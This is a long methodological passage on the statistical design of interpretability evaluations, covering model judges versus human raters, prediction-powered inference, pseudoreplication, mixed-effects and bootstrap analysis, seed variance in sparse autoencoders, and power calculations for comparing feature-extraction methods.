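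The higher scores could also come from reduced noise rather than bias, because noise lowers every correlation and a model that removes it should raise them all. In ViT-B/16, the score of MAIA, which does not learn from SigLIP, rose by nearly the same factor as that of Linear Explanations. The same method also scored highest when the researchers replaced SigLIP with SigLIP 2, but the two models are too similar for this to rule out a shared bias. The human ratings support a narrower conclusion, that Linear Explanations is probably at least as good as CLIP-Dissect and better than the other three methods.

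### Why the pilot found fewer errors

In the 2025 version of the paper, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated an error rate of 13% instead of 23%. That estimate came from a pilot with 5 neurons, 300 images per neuron and nine raters per image, for a total of 13,500 ratings. If the ratings were independent, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points, and a 10-point jump would be practically impossible.

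The pilot had many ratings but only five concepts, and the researchers had picked clear ones such as "lizard". Suppose error rates vary between concepts with a standard deviation of 10 points. An average over 5 concepts then has a standard error of 4.5 points, however many people rate each image. A 10-point difference between that average and a later one over 10 concepts is less than two standard errors. Different images and workers may also have contributed to the difference.

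The pilot also led the researchers to underestimate the study's cost. The 2025 version estimated the combined saving at a factor of about 150 and planned for 90 images and two raters per description, at a total cost of $720. The expected average error in the correlations was 12% to 16%. The final design cost three times as much and had an expected error of 20% to 25%.

Underestimating the error rate also makes Bayesian labels too confident. With β at 5%, three "yes" answers imply a 94% probability that the concept is present if raters err 13% of the time, but only 66% if they err 23% of the time. A pilot to measure rater error should therefore cover many concepts with a few ratings each, and choose the concepts the same way the main study does.

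### When a model judge can stand in for people

In the validation by Oikarinen and colleagues, SigLIP alone had an error only about 15% higher than that of the human study with SigLIP's help. Matching SigLIP's accuracy with human ratings alone took about 800 ratings per description, and the main study collected 540. On this evidence, the main study's human ratings alone would have been less accurate than SigLIP's scores. But the validation used ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well, so the result may not extend to unusual concepts.

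The Machine Interpretability Score, introduced by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), was an earlier attempt to replace people altogether. It automates the two-alternative forced choice task with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new images, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. It chooses the image with the larger result, and a wider margin means a higher estimated probability of being right. The score is the average of this probability over 20 questions.

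The researchers compared the program's scores with the human answers from their 2023 study. Averages for the nine models, some tested in more than one condition, correlated at 0.98 with the human averages. Scores for single units correlated at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated even a perfect measure could reach, given the noise in human scores based on 30 judgments each.

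They also used the score to predict how people would do on units that no one had yet rated. From these units, they selected the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and 236 new participants judged them. People did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring units. The correlation was 0.85, partly because they chose units with extreme scores.

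This is strong evidence that the score can separate clear units from unclear ones in ordinary image classifiers. Close comparisons are harder because average scores across 835 vision models ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, so an error of 0.02 for one type of network could change its rank considerably. The researchers also suggest training networks to score highly. That might produce features that DreamSim rates as consistent but people do not, a case the validation did not cover.

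Agreement on single answers is weaker evidence that a model can replace people. In the *C2R* user study (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people's answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but their feature scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the model's. The correlation was 0.63 for one person and 0.86 for another, although both matched the model on about 97% of answers. With 30 features, the 95% confidence interval around 0.74 runs from 0.52 to 0.87.

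The high match rate shows that the people and the model interpreted the material similarly. GPT-5-mini predicted correctly about 92% of the time for the two kinds of autoencoder in the user study. If people were also right 92% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, the two would agree on only 85% of answers. The actual match rate was higher, so they must have made mostly the same mistakes, probably because the features did not behave as the examples suggested.

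Whether 97.3% is high enough depends on the size of the differences being studied. Four of the five autoencoder types scored between 91.2% and 92.4%, and the fifth scored 87.6%. If most of the 2.7% of mismatched answers lowered the score of one type, the order of the top four could change, while the fifth would probably stay last. The user study spread 30 features over two types and five settings, which left about three features per combination, too few to check for such a bias. Jin and colleagues claim only that their method does not noticeably reduce interpretability, and supporting that claim takes less precision than ranking the types.

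A model judge can also respond to things unrelated to the feature. The protein study *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the intruder among five stretches of protein. Over 5,640 questions, its accuracy rose from 28% when the intruder came first to 40% when it came last. The researchers placed the intruders at random, so this bias added noise without favouring any feature. The same bias could create a gap of several percentage points between two methods if a study fixed the intruder's position for one and varied it for the other.

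The judge also relied heavily on the identity of the highlighted amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A rule that compared only these amino acids was right 36% of the time, slightly more often than Claude at 34%. In 150 questions where the intruder had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the other stretches, Claude was right 15% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so it showed no sign of recognising the biological context that distinguishes some features. The prompt's instruction to start from amino acid identity probably strengthened this tendency.

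The token limit on Claude's answers had an even larger effect. On 20 features known to respond to a single amino acid, Claude scored 17% with a limit of 16 tokens and 97% with a limit of 512. Without these known features, the team could easily have concluded that the autoencoder had learned nothing interpretable. A model judge needs such positive controls for the same reason that human raters need catch trials. They do not replace a comparison with human raters, though, which the study did not include.

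Shortcuts can affect judges of written descriptions too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural patterns in public evaluation data that could inflate the scores of a dictionary or a description method. The scores of a judge that uses such patterns might still correlate well with people's ratings on one set of features and fail to on another.

### Correcting a model judge with human judgments

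Researchers don't have to choose between a few human judgments and many model judgments. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine them. A model judge scores a large number of features, people score a small random sample, and the sample shows how far the model's average is from the human one. The estimate of the human average is

(1/N) Σ f̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

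where f̃ⱼ are the model's scores for N features that only it has judged, and Yᵢ and fᵢ are the human and model scores for the n features that both have judged. Suppose the model averages 70% on 1,000 features. On another 50 features it averages 69% and people average 75%. The correction is 6 points, so the estimated human average over all features is 76%.

The result is unbiased even if the model is a poor judge, because the correction removes its average error. Its precision does depend on the model. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a refined version that multiplies all the model's scores by a weight λ, which is close to zero when they carry little information about the human scores. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

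(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)),

where σ² is the variance of the human scores and ρ is their correlation with the model's scores. When N is much larger than n, the number of features that people need to judge falls by a share of about ρ².

| Correlation between human and model scores | Features that people must judge, instead of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75 |
| 0.74 | 45 |
| 0.84 | 29 |
| 0.90 | 19 |
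| 0.95 | 10 |

The correlation of 0.84 that Paulo and Belrose found between human and Claude scores would thus save about 70% of the human work, provided the model judges many more features than people do. With 50 features judged by both and only 200 others judged by the model, the saving would be 56%. The relevant ρ is the observed correlation, uncorrected for noise, because the study has to average out the noise in the human scores too. Collecting only one judgment per feature lowers ρ and makes the model less useful.

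The saving can be modest even when a model often agrees with people. Suppose people call 75% of features coherent, and a model agrees on 90% of those and on 80% of the rest. The model and people then agree on 87.5% of features, but their judgments have a correlation of 0.68, and the saving is 46%. The simpler, unweighted version would save 34%, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

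A weak judge can make the simple version worse than human judgments alone. If the model agreed on only 70% of the coherent features and 60% of the rest, the team would need 65% more human judgments than if it ignored the model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that its own correction method beats human-only evaluation only under certain conditions. The best weight avoids this in theory, but researchers must estimate it from the same small human sample, which adds some error.

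Comparing two extraction methods requires a separate correction for each. Suppose people would score methods A and B at 75% each, while a model judge scores A at 75% and B at 65%. This could happen if the judge relied mainly on simple cues, as in the protein study, and B's features depended more on context. With 5,000 features per method and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the gap between the model's averages would be 0.5 points. The 10-point gap would be highly statistically significant, even though people would score the methods equally. Having the model judge more features would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

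Checking the judge on A alone would not reveal the error. The correction for A is zero, so applying it to B leaves the gap at 10 points. A correction of any size would cancel in the subtraction if it came from one method and were applied to both. If people judge 40 features from each method, B's correction will be about 10 points and the gap will disappear. With a correlation of 0.84 within each method, the standard error of the corrected gap would be about 3 points, compared with 5.6 points for the human judgments alone.

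The saving works differently when both methods are applied to the same items, for example when both describe the same neurons. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied this design for machine translation, where several systems translate the same sentences. They showed that the saving is the squared correlation between the human and model score differences. The correlation between the scores themselves can be misleading. A judge's scores could correlate at 0.86 with people's for each method because they reflect which neurons are easy to describe, but if they don't reflect which of two descriptions of a neuron is better, the judge would save no human work in that comparison.

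For the correction to be reliable, people must judge a random sample of the features that the model judges, because a correction based on the clearest features may not fit the others. If AI wrote some of the supposedly human answers, the correction would be too small. The method estimates only what these raters would say, so it can't make up for subject knowledge they lack.

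## What counts as an independent observation

A model judge or a large crowd can easily supply thousands of judgments, but if they all concern the same ten features, they reveal little about the rest of the dictionary. A claim that method A yields more coherent features than method B also covers features that nobody has rated, usually other raters, and often dictionaries that nobody has trained yet. The features, raters and training runs in a study are therefore three separate samples, and the size of each limits how precise the result can be.

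### The variance of a method's average

If a study spreads its judgments evenly, the variance of a method's average score is approximately

σ²(feature)/F + σ²(rater)/R + σ²(residual)/N + σ²(run)/T.

- F is the number of features judged for the method, and σ²(feature) is the variance of their true scores.
- R is the number of raters, and σ²(rater) is the variance of their personal averages, which differ because some people are more skilled or more lenient.
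- N is the total number of judgments. σ²(residual) is the variation in single judgments that the other terms leave unexplained, including lucky guesses and one rater's particular difficulty with one feature.
- T is the number of times the researchers trained the method from scratch, and σ²(run) is the variance of the true average score between such runs.

The standard error of the average is the square root of this sum. If two methods have separate samples, the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the variances of the two averages.

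Suppose a team judges 10 features per method and collects 1,000 judgments of each feature, or 10,000 per method. The feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 around an average of 0.80. A single right-or-wrong answer then has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, of which the features account for 0.15² = 0.0225. Leaving raters and runs aside, the variance of each method's average is

0.0225/10 + 0.1375/10,000 ≈ 0.00226,

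and the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.00226) ≈ 0.067. A team that treated all the judgments as independent would get √(2 × 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.006.

If the observed gap is 10 points, it is 1.5 standard errors from zero, although the second calculation puts it at almost 18. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +24 points, so the result is inconclusive. Collecting more judgments of the same features would not help, because the feature term alone gives a standard error of 0.067.

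Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things. In this example, 10,000 judgments of 10 features provide about as much information as 71 judgments of 71 different features. Even if the two methods were equally coherent, the mistaken analysis would give a significant difference 87% of the time.

### Words, faces and features

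Psychologists who study language had the same problem. An experiment might compare how quickly people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs. Researchers would treat the participants as a sample of people but the forty words as the whole language. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A fixed effect is one whose levels are the only ones of interest, whereas the levels of a random effect are a sample from a larger population.

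Clark's remedy combined two tests. The first, F₁, asks whether the difference would hold for new participants, and the second, F₂, whether it would hold for new words. The combined statistic,

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂),

is always smaller than either. In the ten-feature example F₂ is about 2.2, so even an F₁ of 20 would give a min F′ of only 2.0, far from significance. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that a test covering only one of the two samples can produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also found min F′ to be overly cautious when the words differ little from one another.

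Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected to how researchers had applied Clark's argument. Experimenters often match the words in the two conditions or use every word in both, which removes much of the variation that the correction is meant to account for. The objection applies when two methods describe the same neurons, but not when a study compares two dictionaries, because each feature belongs to only one of them.

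*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) extended a 2014 paper by the same psychologists on statistical power when people respond to samples of stimuli. With a fixed set of stimuli, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be well below 100%. In the ten-feature example, a true gap of 10 points would produce a significant result at most about 29% of the time, however many people took part. Researchers tend to overlook this limit, and studies in one area of psychology used an average of 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

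In one example from the review, 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variance, differences between raters for 15%, individual tastes for particular faces for 33%, and error for the remaining 26%. A pilot study could divide the variance in feature ratings in the same way, provided several raters judge each feature more than once.

The argument also applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new participants. New raters who judge the original twenty features can confirm that those features are coherent, but not whether they happened to be more coherent than features in general.

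### Mixed-effects regression and the bootstrap

The simplest sound analysis is to average all the judgments of each feature and compare the two sets of averages with a t-test. The ten-feature study then has 20 observations instead of 20,000. This analysis accounts for variation between features but not for differences between raters.

Mixed-effects regression handles both by modelling each judgment as a sum of parts. For judgment k, by rater j, of feature i from method m,

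score = β₀ + β₁m + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼm + eᵢⱼₖ.

If m is 0 for method B and 1 for method A, β₁ is the average gap between the methods. The random effects are u, v and w. Here u is how far a feature lies from its method's average, v is a rater's leniency towards method B, and w is how far that rater's own gap between the methods departs from β₁. The remaining noise is e. In the statistical language R, the model is `score ~ method + (method | rater) + (1 | feature)`. Omitting the feature term would repeat the mistake that Clark described. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers usually model the log-odds of a correct answer instead of the score.

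The model estimates the variation between raters using only the raters in the study. With five raters, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between them runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With two, it runs from 0.4 to 32 times. The software may then estimate this standard deviation as zero, which treats the two raters as interchangeable, or it may fail to converge. Judd and colleagues generally favour including every random effect that the design allows, and dropping complex interactions if the model does not converge. With two raters, it is more honest to report each person's results separately and limit the conclusion to those two people.

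The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The researcher draws 10 features at random, with replacement, from the 10 features of method A, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. All the judgments of each feature stay together. The researcher does the same for method B, calculates the gap between the methods, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated their intervals this way, resampling unit averages instead of single judgments.

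The bootstrap needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful when many features score near 100% and a few near chance. But it treats the sampled features as representative of the whole dictionary, and a small sample represents it poorly. With 10 features per method the interval is roughly 12% too narrow, and with 5 it is about 24% too narrow. A small sample can also miss an entire type of feature. If 5% of a dictionary's features are meaningless, 60% of samples of 10 will contain none, and resampling can't add any. With few features, the usual mixed-effects tests for right-or-wrong answers also understate the uncertainty.

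Resampling features alone keeps the raters fixed, so the interval describes how these same raters would judge other features. Resampling both raters and features accounts for variation in both, though the intervals tend to be somewhat too wide.

A simulation can show whether an analysis is reliable for a given design. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes how to estimate power this way. The researcher generates many artificial datasets with a known difference, runs the planned test on each, and counts the significant results. If the researcher sets the difference to zero, the same program gives the false positive rate, which should be close to 5%.

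### The same raters, but different features

Suppose five raters judge method A and another five judge method B, and raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. Differences between the raters then add a standard error of √(2 × 25/5) ≈ 3.2 points to the estimated gap between the methods. If the same five people judge both methods, each rater's overall leniency cancels out. The only rater variation left is in their personal gaps between the two methods, the w in the regression. For example, a rater who knows lichens may find B's features clearer but not A's. If the personal gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, they add a standard error of only 2/√5 ≈ 0.9 points.

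Zimmermann and colleagues recruited separate workers for each model and let nobody take part twice, because practice on one model could have improved performance on the next. Using separate groups reduced precision only slightly, since with at least 63 workers per model, the same 5-point spread between raters would add about 0.9 points to the standard error of the difference between two models. With only a few raters, it is better to have everyone judge both methods in a random order.

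Pairing the features would help even more. When two methods describe the same neurons, some neurons are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are compared. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.70, the standard error in the ten-feature example falls from 0.067 to 0.037. But two dictionaries have no features in common by construction, so feature 217 in one is unrelated to feature 217 in the other. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores when they tested different types of autoencoder. On one automated test, the largest gap on the smaller language model was 0.44 standard deviations, but the same two types differed by only 0.01 on another test.

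Researchers can pair some features afterwards by looking for similar directions in the two dictionaries. This restricts the comparison to features that both methods found, but the features that only one method finds may be the main reason to prefer that method. The shared features are also unlikely to be typical, since features that reappear in several dictionaries tend to receive better automated scores.

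### Drawing features at random

These standard errors assume that the judged features are a random sample. If a team picks the features with the most striking examples, its average describes only features of that kind, and judging more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The safest procedure is to number every eligible feature and select the sample with a random number generator.

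Sampling units at random requires deciding whether to give equal weight to layers or to units. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer at random and then a unit within it. This gave each layer the same weight in the average. If they had drawn from all units at once, the average would have described the typical unit instead of the typical layer.

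Some dictionary features are dead, meaning they never activate on the available data, so there are no examples to show a rater. Suppose dictionary A's active features average 80% in a six-image intruder task and 5% of its features are dead, while dictionary B's active features average 84% and 30% are dead. If the team excludes dead features, B leads by 4 points. If it counts them as incoherent and gives them the chance score of 17%, A leads by 77% to 64%. Excluding dead features suits someone who will only look at active ones, while including them suits someone who wants to know how much of a dictionary of a given size is usable. The team should choose one as its main result before it sees any scores.

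Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) marked features as dead during training if they had not activated for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A feature that activates once in a million tokens would usually be marked dead under that rule, yet a corpus of 100 million tokens would contain about a hundred examples of it. To find about 250 active features in each language model, van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 candidates for the smaller model but 2,000 for the larger one, where features activated less often. Their results for the larger model therefore describe a more selective group of features.

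Excluding rare features can also favour one method, because rare features may be less coherent. A workable rule might be to include every feature that activates at least 20 times in 10 million tokens of a named corpus. The team would apply the rule to both methods and report how many features it excluded from each.

### One dictionary per method

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, so a different random seed produces a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction it writes to. Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small language model Pythia 160M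 shared 42% of their features, and dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared features still had descriptions that predicted their activity well.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different language models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule that compared only the second of the two directions. About half of their features reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. These unstable features activated less than half as often as the stable ones and had lower automated scores. Many of them responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

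These findings show that features vary from run to run, but they don't show that average coherence does. Two dictionaries could share no features and still be equally coherent on average, much as two random samples of voters can contain different people and give the same poll result. The σ²(run) in the formula is the variance of average coherence across runs, so measuring it requires scores from several runs of the same method.

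Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored four variants of one type of autoencoder at nine points during training, with three seeds for each variant. For automated scores of feature descriptions, differences between variants made up 16% of the variance, differences between seeds 11%, and changes within a run 72%. The true effect of the seed may be smaller than 11%, because each seed's average covers only nine scores. If the changes within a run were independent noise, they would contribute 72/9 = 8 of those 11 percentage points.

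The seed mattered much more on another test, which measured how well a single feature could identify attributes such as a text's language or a person's profession. The seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%, and a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. Chanin describes three seeds as the minimum for such an analysis and the individual shares of variance as imprecise. The scores also came from automated tests, so human judgments could vary between runs by a quite different amount.

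Even a small σ²(run) eventually becomes the main limit. In the earlier study with 10,000 judgments per method, suppose that each method has its own 50 raters, that the raters' averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the averages of different training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The table gives each source's contribution to the variance of one method's average, in squared percentage points.

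| Source | 10 features, 1 run | 1,000 features, 1 run | 1,000 features, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 22.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Raters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training runs | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Standard error of the gap (points) | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The training run accounts for little of the variance when a study uses 10 features, but for more than four fifths when it uses 1,000 features from a single dictionary. Only more training runs can reduce this part of the variance. Using 200 features from each of five dictionaries takes no more human work than using 1,000 from one, although the team has to pay for the extra training.

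A team with one dictionary per method can't estimate the run term. Its confidence interval will omit the 4.0 and be about ±2.6 points instead of ±6. The narrower interval is correct for a claim about those two dictionaries, which may be all that matters to someone choosing between two published ones. A claim that one training method is better than the other needs the wider interval. Using the same seed for both methods does not help, because different training procedures can turn the same starting numbers into unrelated dictionaries.

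## How many features and judgments a comparison needs

Researchers use a power analysis before a study to calculate how much data they need to detect a difference of a given size. Zimmermann and colleagues published the full power analysis for their 2023 comparison of nine vision models, so readers can follow each step and check what the finished study could detect.

### Planning for a ten-point gap

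The researchers ran a pilot in which they and other lab members judged units from two models, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 trained to withstand deliberately manipulated images. Average accuracy differed by 0.10 between the models, and the unit scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the effect size was 0.10/0.15 = 0.67. The researchers also decided that a gap of 10 percentage points or more would matter in practice. That threshold is a better basis for planning than the pilot's gap, which is imprecise because the pilot was small.

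They chose a significance level of 0.01, strict enough to run five tests with an overall false positive rate of about 5%, and a power of 0.95. For a comparison of two averages, the number of units per model is then

2 × (2.58 + 1.64)² / (0.10/0.15)² ≈ 80.

An observed gap is significant at the 0.01 level if it is at least 2.58 standard errors from zero. For 95% of studies to find a significant gap, the true gap must be 1.64 standard errors above that threshold. Accuracies between 50% and 100% do not follow a normal distribution, so the researchers planned to use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages. This test needs slightly more data, and they used software to calculate that they needed 86 units per model.

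They also wanted the standard error of each unit's score to be at most about 0.1. With 30 judgments the standard error is at most √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.09, so they asked ten questions per unit and had three workers answer each one. A worker could answer about 40 questions without losing focus. Since 86 × 30/40 is not a whole number, they reduced the sample to 84 units, which requires exactly 63 workers per model. The experiment cost about $12,000, including platform fees and payments to workers who failed the checks. Judging all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about $25,000.

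### Nine models and 36 comparisons

The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on a million images and others on 400 million. With natural example images, people scored about 80% on all nine, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. With synthetic examples, people scored significantly higher on the robust ResNet-50 than on any other model tested except GoogLeNet, which it had been paired with in the pilot.

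Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally interpretable, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nearly two false positives on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Zimmermann and colleagues used the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false positive among the 36 tests at 5% or less.

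The correction reduces power, and the plan had allowed for only five tests. Suppose the units' true scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 30 judgments add about 7 points of noise to each score. The standard error of the gap between two models is then about 2.5 points. The last column uses the Bonferroni threshold.

| True gap between two models | Power for a single test | Power when correcting for 36 tests |
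|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98% | 77% |
| 5 points | 50% | 11% |
| 3 points | 22% | 2% |

The study would therefore probably have detected a 10-point gap between two models, but it would usually have missed a gap of 3 to 5 points, so the lack of significant differences is only weak evidence against gaps of that size. The newest models also scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest, which gives some further support to the conclusion that scale did not help.

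Researchers can limit how many extra features the correction for multiple comparisons requires by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. At 80% power, correcting for all 36 pairs of nine methods requires about 2.1 times as many features as a single test. Comparing one new method with the eight existing ones requires 1.6 times as many. Skipping the correction is common but risky. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

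### From a gap to a number of features

The variance formula from the previous section also gives the required sample. If a study judges F features per method and collects k judgments of each, and if differences between raters and training runs are left aside, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × (σ²(feature) + σ²(residual)/k) / F).

A test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total. Setting the true gap Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for F gives

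F = 15.7 × (σ²(feature) + σ²(residual)/k) / Δ²,

where 15.7 is 2 × 2.80². For 90% power, the factor is 21.0.

If features have an average score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the previous section's example, σ²(feature) is 0.0225 and σ²(residual) is 0.1375. With five judgments per feature, detecting a 5-point gap requires 15.7 × (0.0225 + 0.0275)/0.0025 = 314 features per method. The table gives this number for other designs.

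| Judgments per feature | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 1,005 | 6,280 |
| 5 | 79 | 314 | 1,963 |
| 30 | 43 | 171 | 1,063 |
| Unlimited | 36 | 142 | 883 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many features. A study with 100 features per method can't reliably detect a 5-point gap, no matter how many people judge the features.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version of this formula for language model benchmarks, where two models usually answer the same questions. Similarly, two methods for describing features can be compared on the same neurons. If the neurons' true scores under the two methods correlate at 0.70, detecting a 5-point gap requires 72 neurons instead of 171 with 30 judgments each, and 906 instead of 1,005 with one judgment each. Pairing the methods in this way removes variation between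 neurons but not the noise in individual judgments, so it helps most when each neuron has many judgments.

### Spreading judgments over more features

Detecting the 5-point gap takes 1,005 judgments per method with one judgment per feature, and 5,130 with 30 per feature. Zimmermann and colleagues' study used 84 units with 30 judgments each, which gives a minimum detectable difference of about 7.1 points for a single test at 80% power. With the same number of judgments spread over 504 units, five per unit, it would have been 3.9 points. Educational testing involves the same trade-off, with pupils in place of features. According to *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026), a study can reach a standard error of 0.05 with about 500 people answering 10 questions each, or with about 400 people answering 100 each, which takes eight times as many answers.

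New features are not always free, however. Synthetic example images took Zimmermann and colleagues about three hours of GPU time per unit. If adding a feature costs c times as much as one judgment, the cheapest number of judgments per feature is

√(c × σ²(residual)/σ²(feature)).

With the variances above, the best number of judgments per feature is two or three if a feature costs as much as a judgment, and about eight if it costs ten times as much.

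One judgment per feature is enough to compare averages but gives almost no information about any single feature. Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted accurate scores for individual units, which they released to help others develop automated measures, and this justified collecting more judgments per unit. The protein study *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* needed a verdict on each of 141 features, so its model judge answered 24 to 54 intruder questions per feature. A feature counted as interpretable if the judge answered at least half of them correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Even with 24 questions, a meaningless feature would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Requiring only significance at the 5% level would have let through about seven of the 141 features if all of them had been meaningless.

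Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons of two AI models in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* When they measured how far each model's ratings were from the average human rating, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items. Even with 1,000 items, reliable results required at least 25 human ratings per item. When they instead measured the share of items on which one model was closer to the human ratings, adding items helped more.

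Their first case resembles comparing two model judges by how far each one's feature scores are from human scores. Suppose one judge is off by 5 points on every feature and the other by 10. If each human score comes from ten judgments and has a standard error of 15 points, the measured distances will average about 12.6 and 14.5 points, so the 5-point difference shrinks to 1.9. With 100 judgments per feature, the difference would be 4.3. Noise enlarges the distances, and adding features does not correct this, whereas the errors in a simple average of right and wrong answers cancel out.

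### How many raters

The sample sizes in the table don't account for differences between raters. Suppose separate groups judge the two methods, each person answers 40 questions, and raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. The design with 1,005 features and one judgment each would need about 25 people per method, and its power would be about 60% instead of 80%. If 50 people each judged both methods, and the difference between a person's two averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, the power would be about 79%.

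*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) examines this effect for people who rate computer-written summaries. In simulations with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, power depended on whether a few people or as many as 75 gave those judgments. The paper also recommends against collecting repeated judgments of the same summary. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking each rater's behaviour across items in simulations raised p-values and the required budget. For a set of toxic comments, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. A study with one judgment per feature should therefore still recruit many raters and give each a modest number of questions.

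Card and colleagues accounted for differences between raters when they estimated the statistical power of human evaluations in language research. They examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at a 2019 conference. More than half of the experiments collected three ratings per item, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. The researchers estimated how much items and raters vary in several large datasets, then simulated experiments with the same variation to find out what such a design can detect.

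Most of the datasets typically had the higher of two levels of variation. At that level, a comparison with three workers and 100 items could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. At the lower level, detecting a gap of 0.05 took at least ten ratings of each of the 100 items. These figures come from ratings of generated text, so they are only a rough guide to feature judgments. For 100 features with three judgments each, the formula above, which leaves raters out, would put the minimum detectable difference at about 0.10.

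Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, estimated power from a large set of human judgments of summaries. They grouped pairs of systems by the gap in an automatic score, the percentage of the reference summary's words that a system reproduces. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 20% with 100 documents and about 50% with 500. The usual samples of 50 to 100 documents reached 80% power only when the gap exceeded 5 points.

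### Estimating power by simulation

A simulation can include details of a study that the formula leaves out, such as skewed scores, unequal numbers of judgments or a correction for several tests. To check the design with 314 features, a researcher could draw each feature's true score from a beta distribution with parameters 4.9 and 1.2, which has an average of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.15 and a maximum of 1. The program would lower method B's scores by 5 points on average, give each rater their own skill level, and generate five right or wrong answers per feature. It would repeat this a few thousand times, and the estimated power is the share of these datasets in which the planned test gives a significant result in the right direction.

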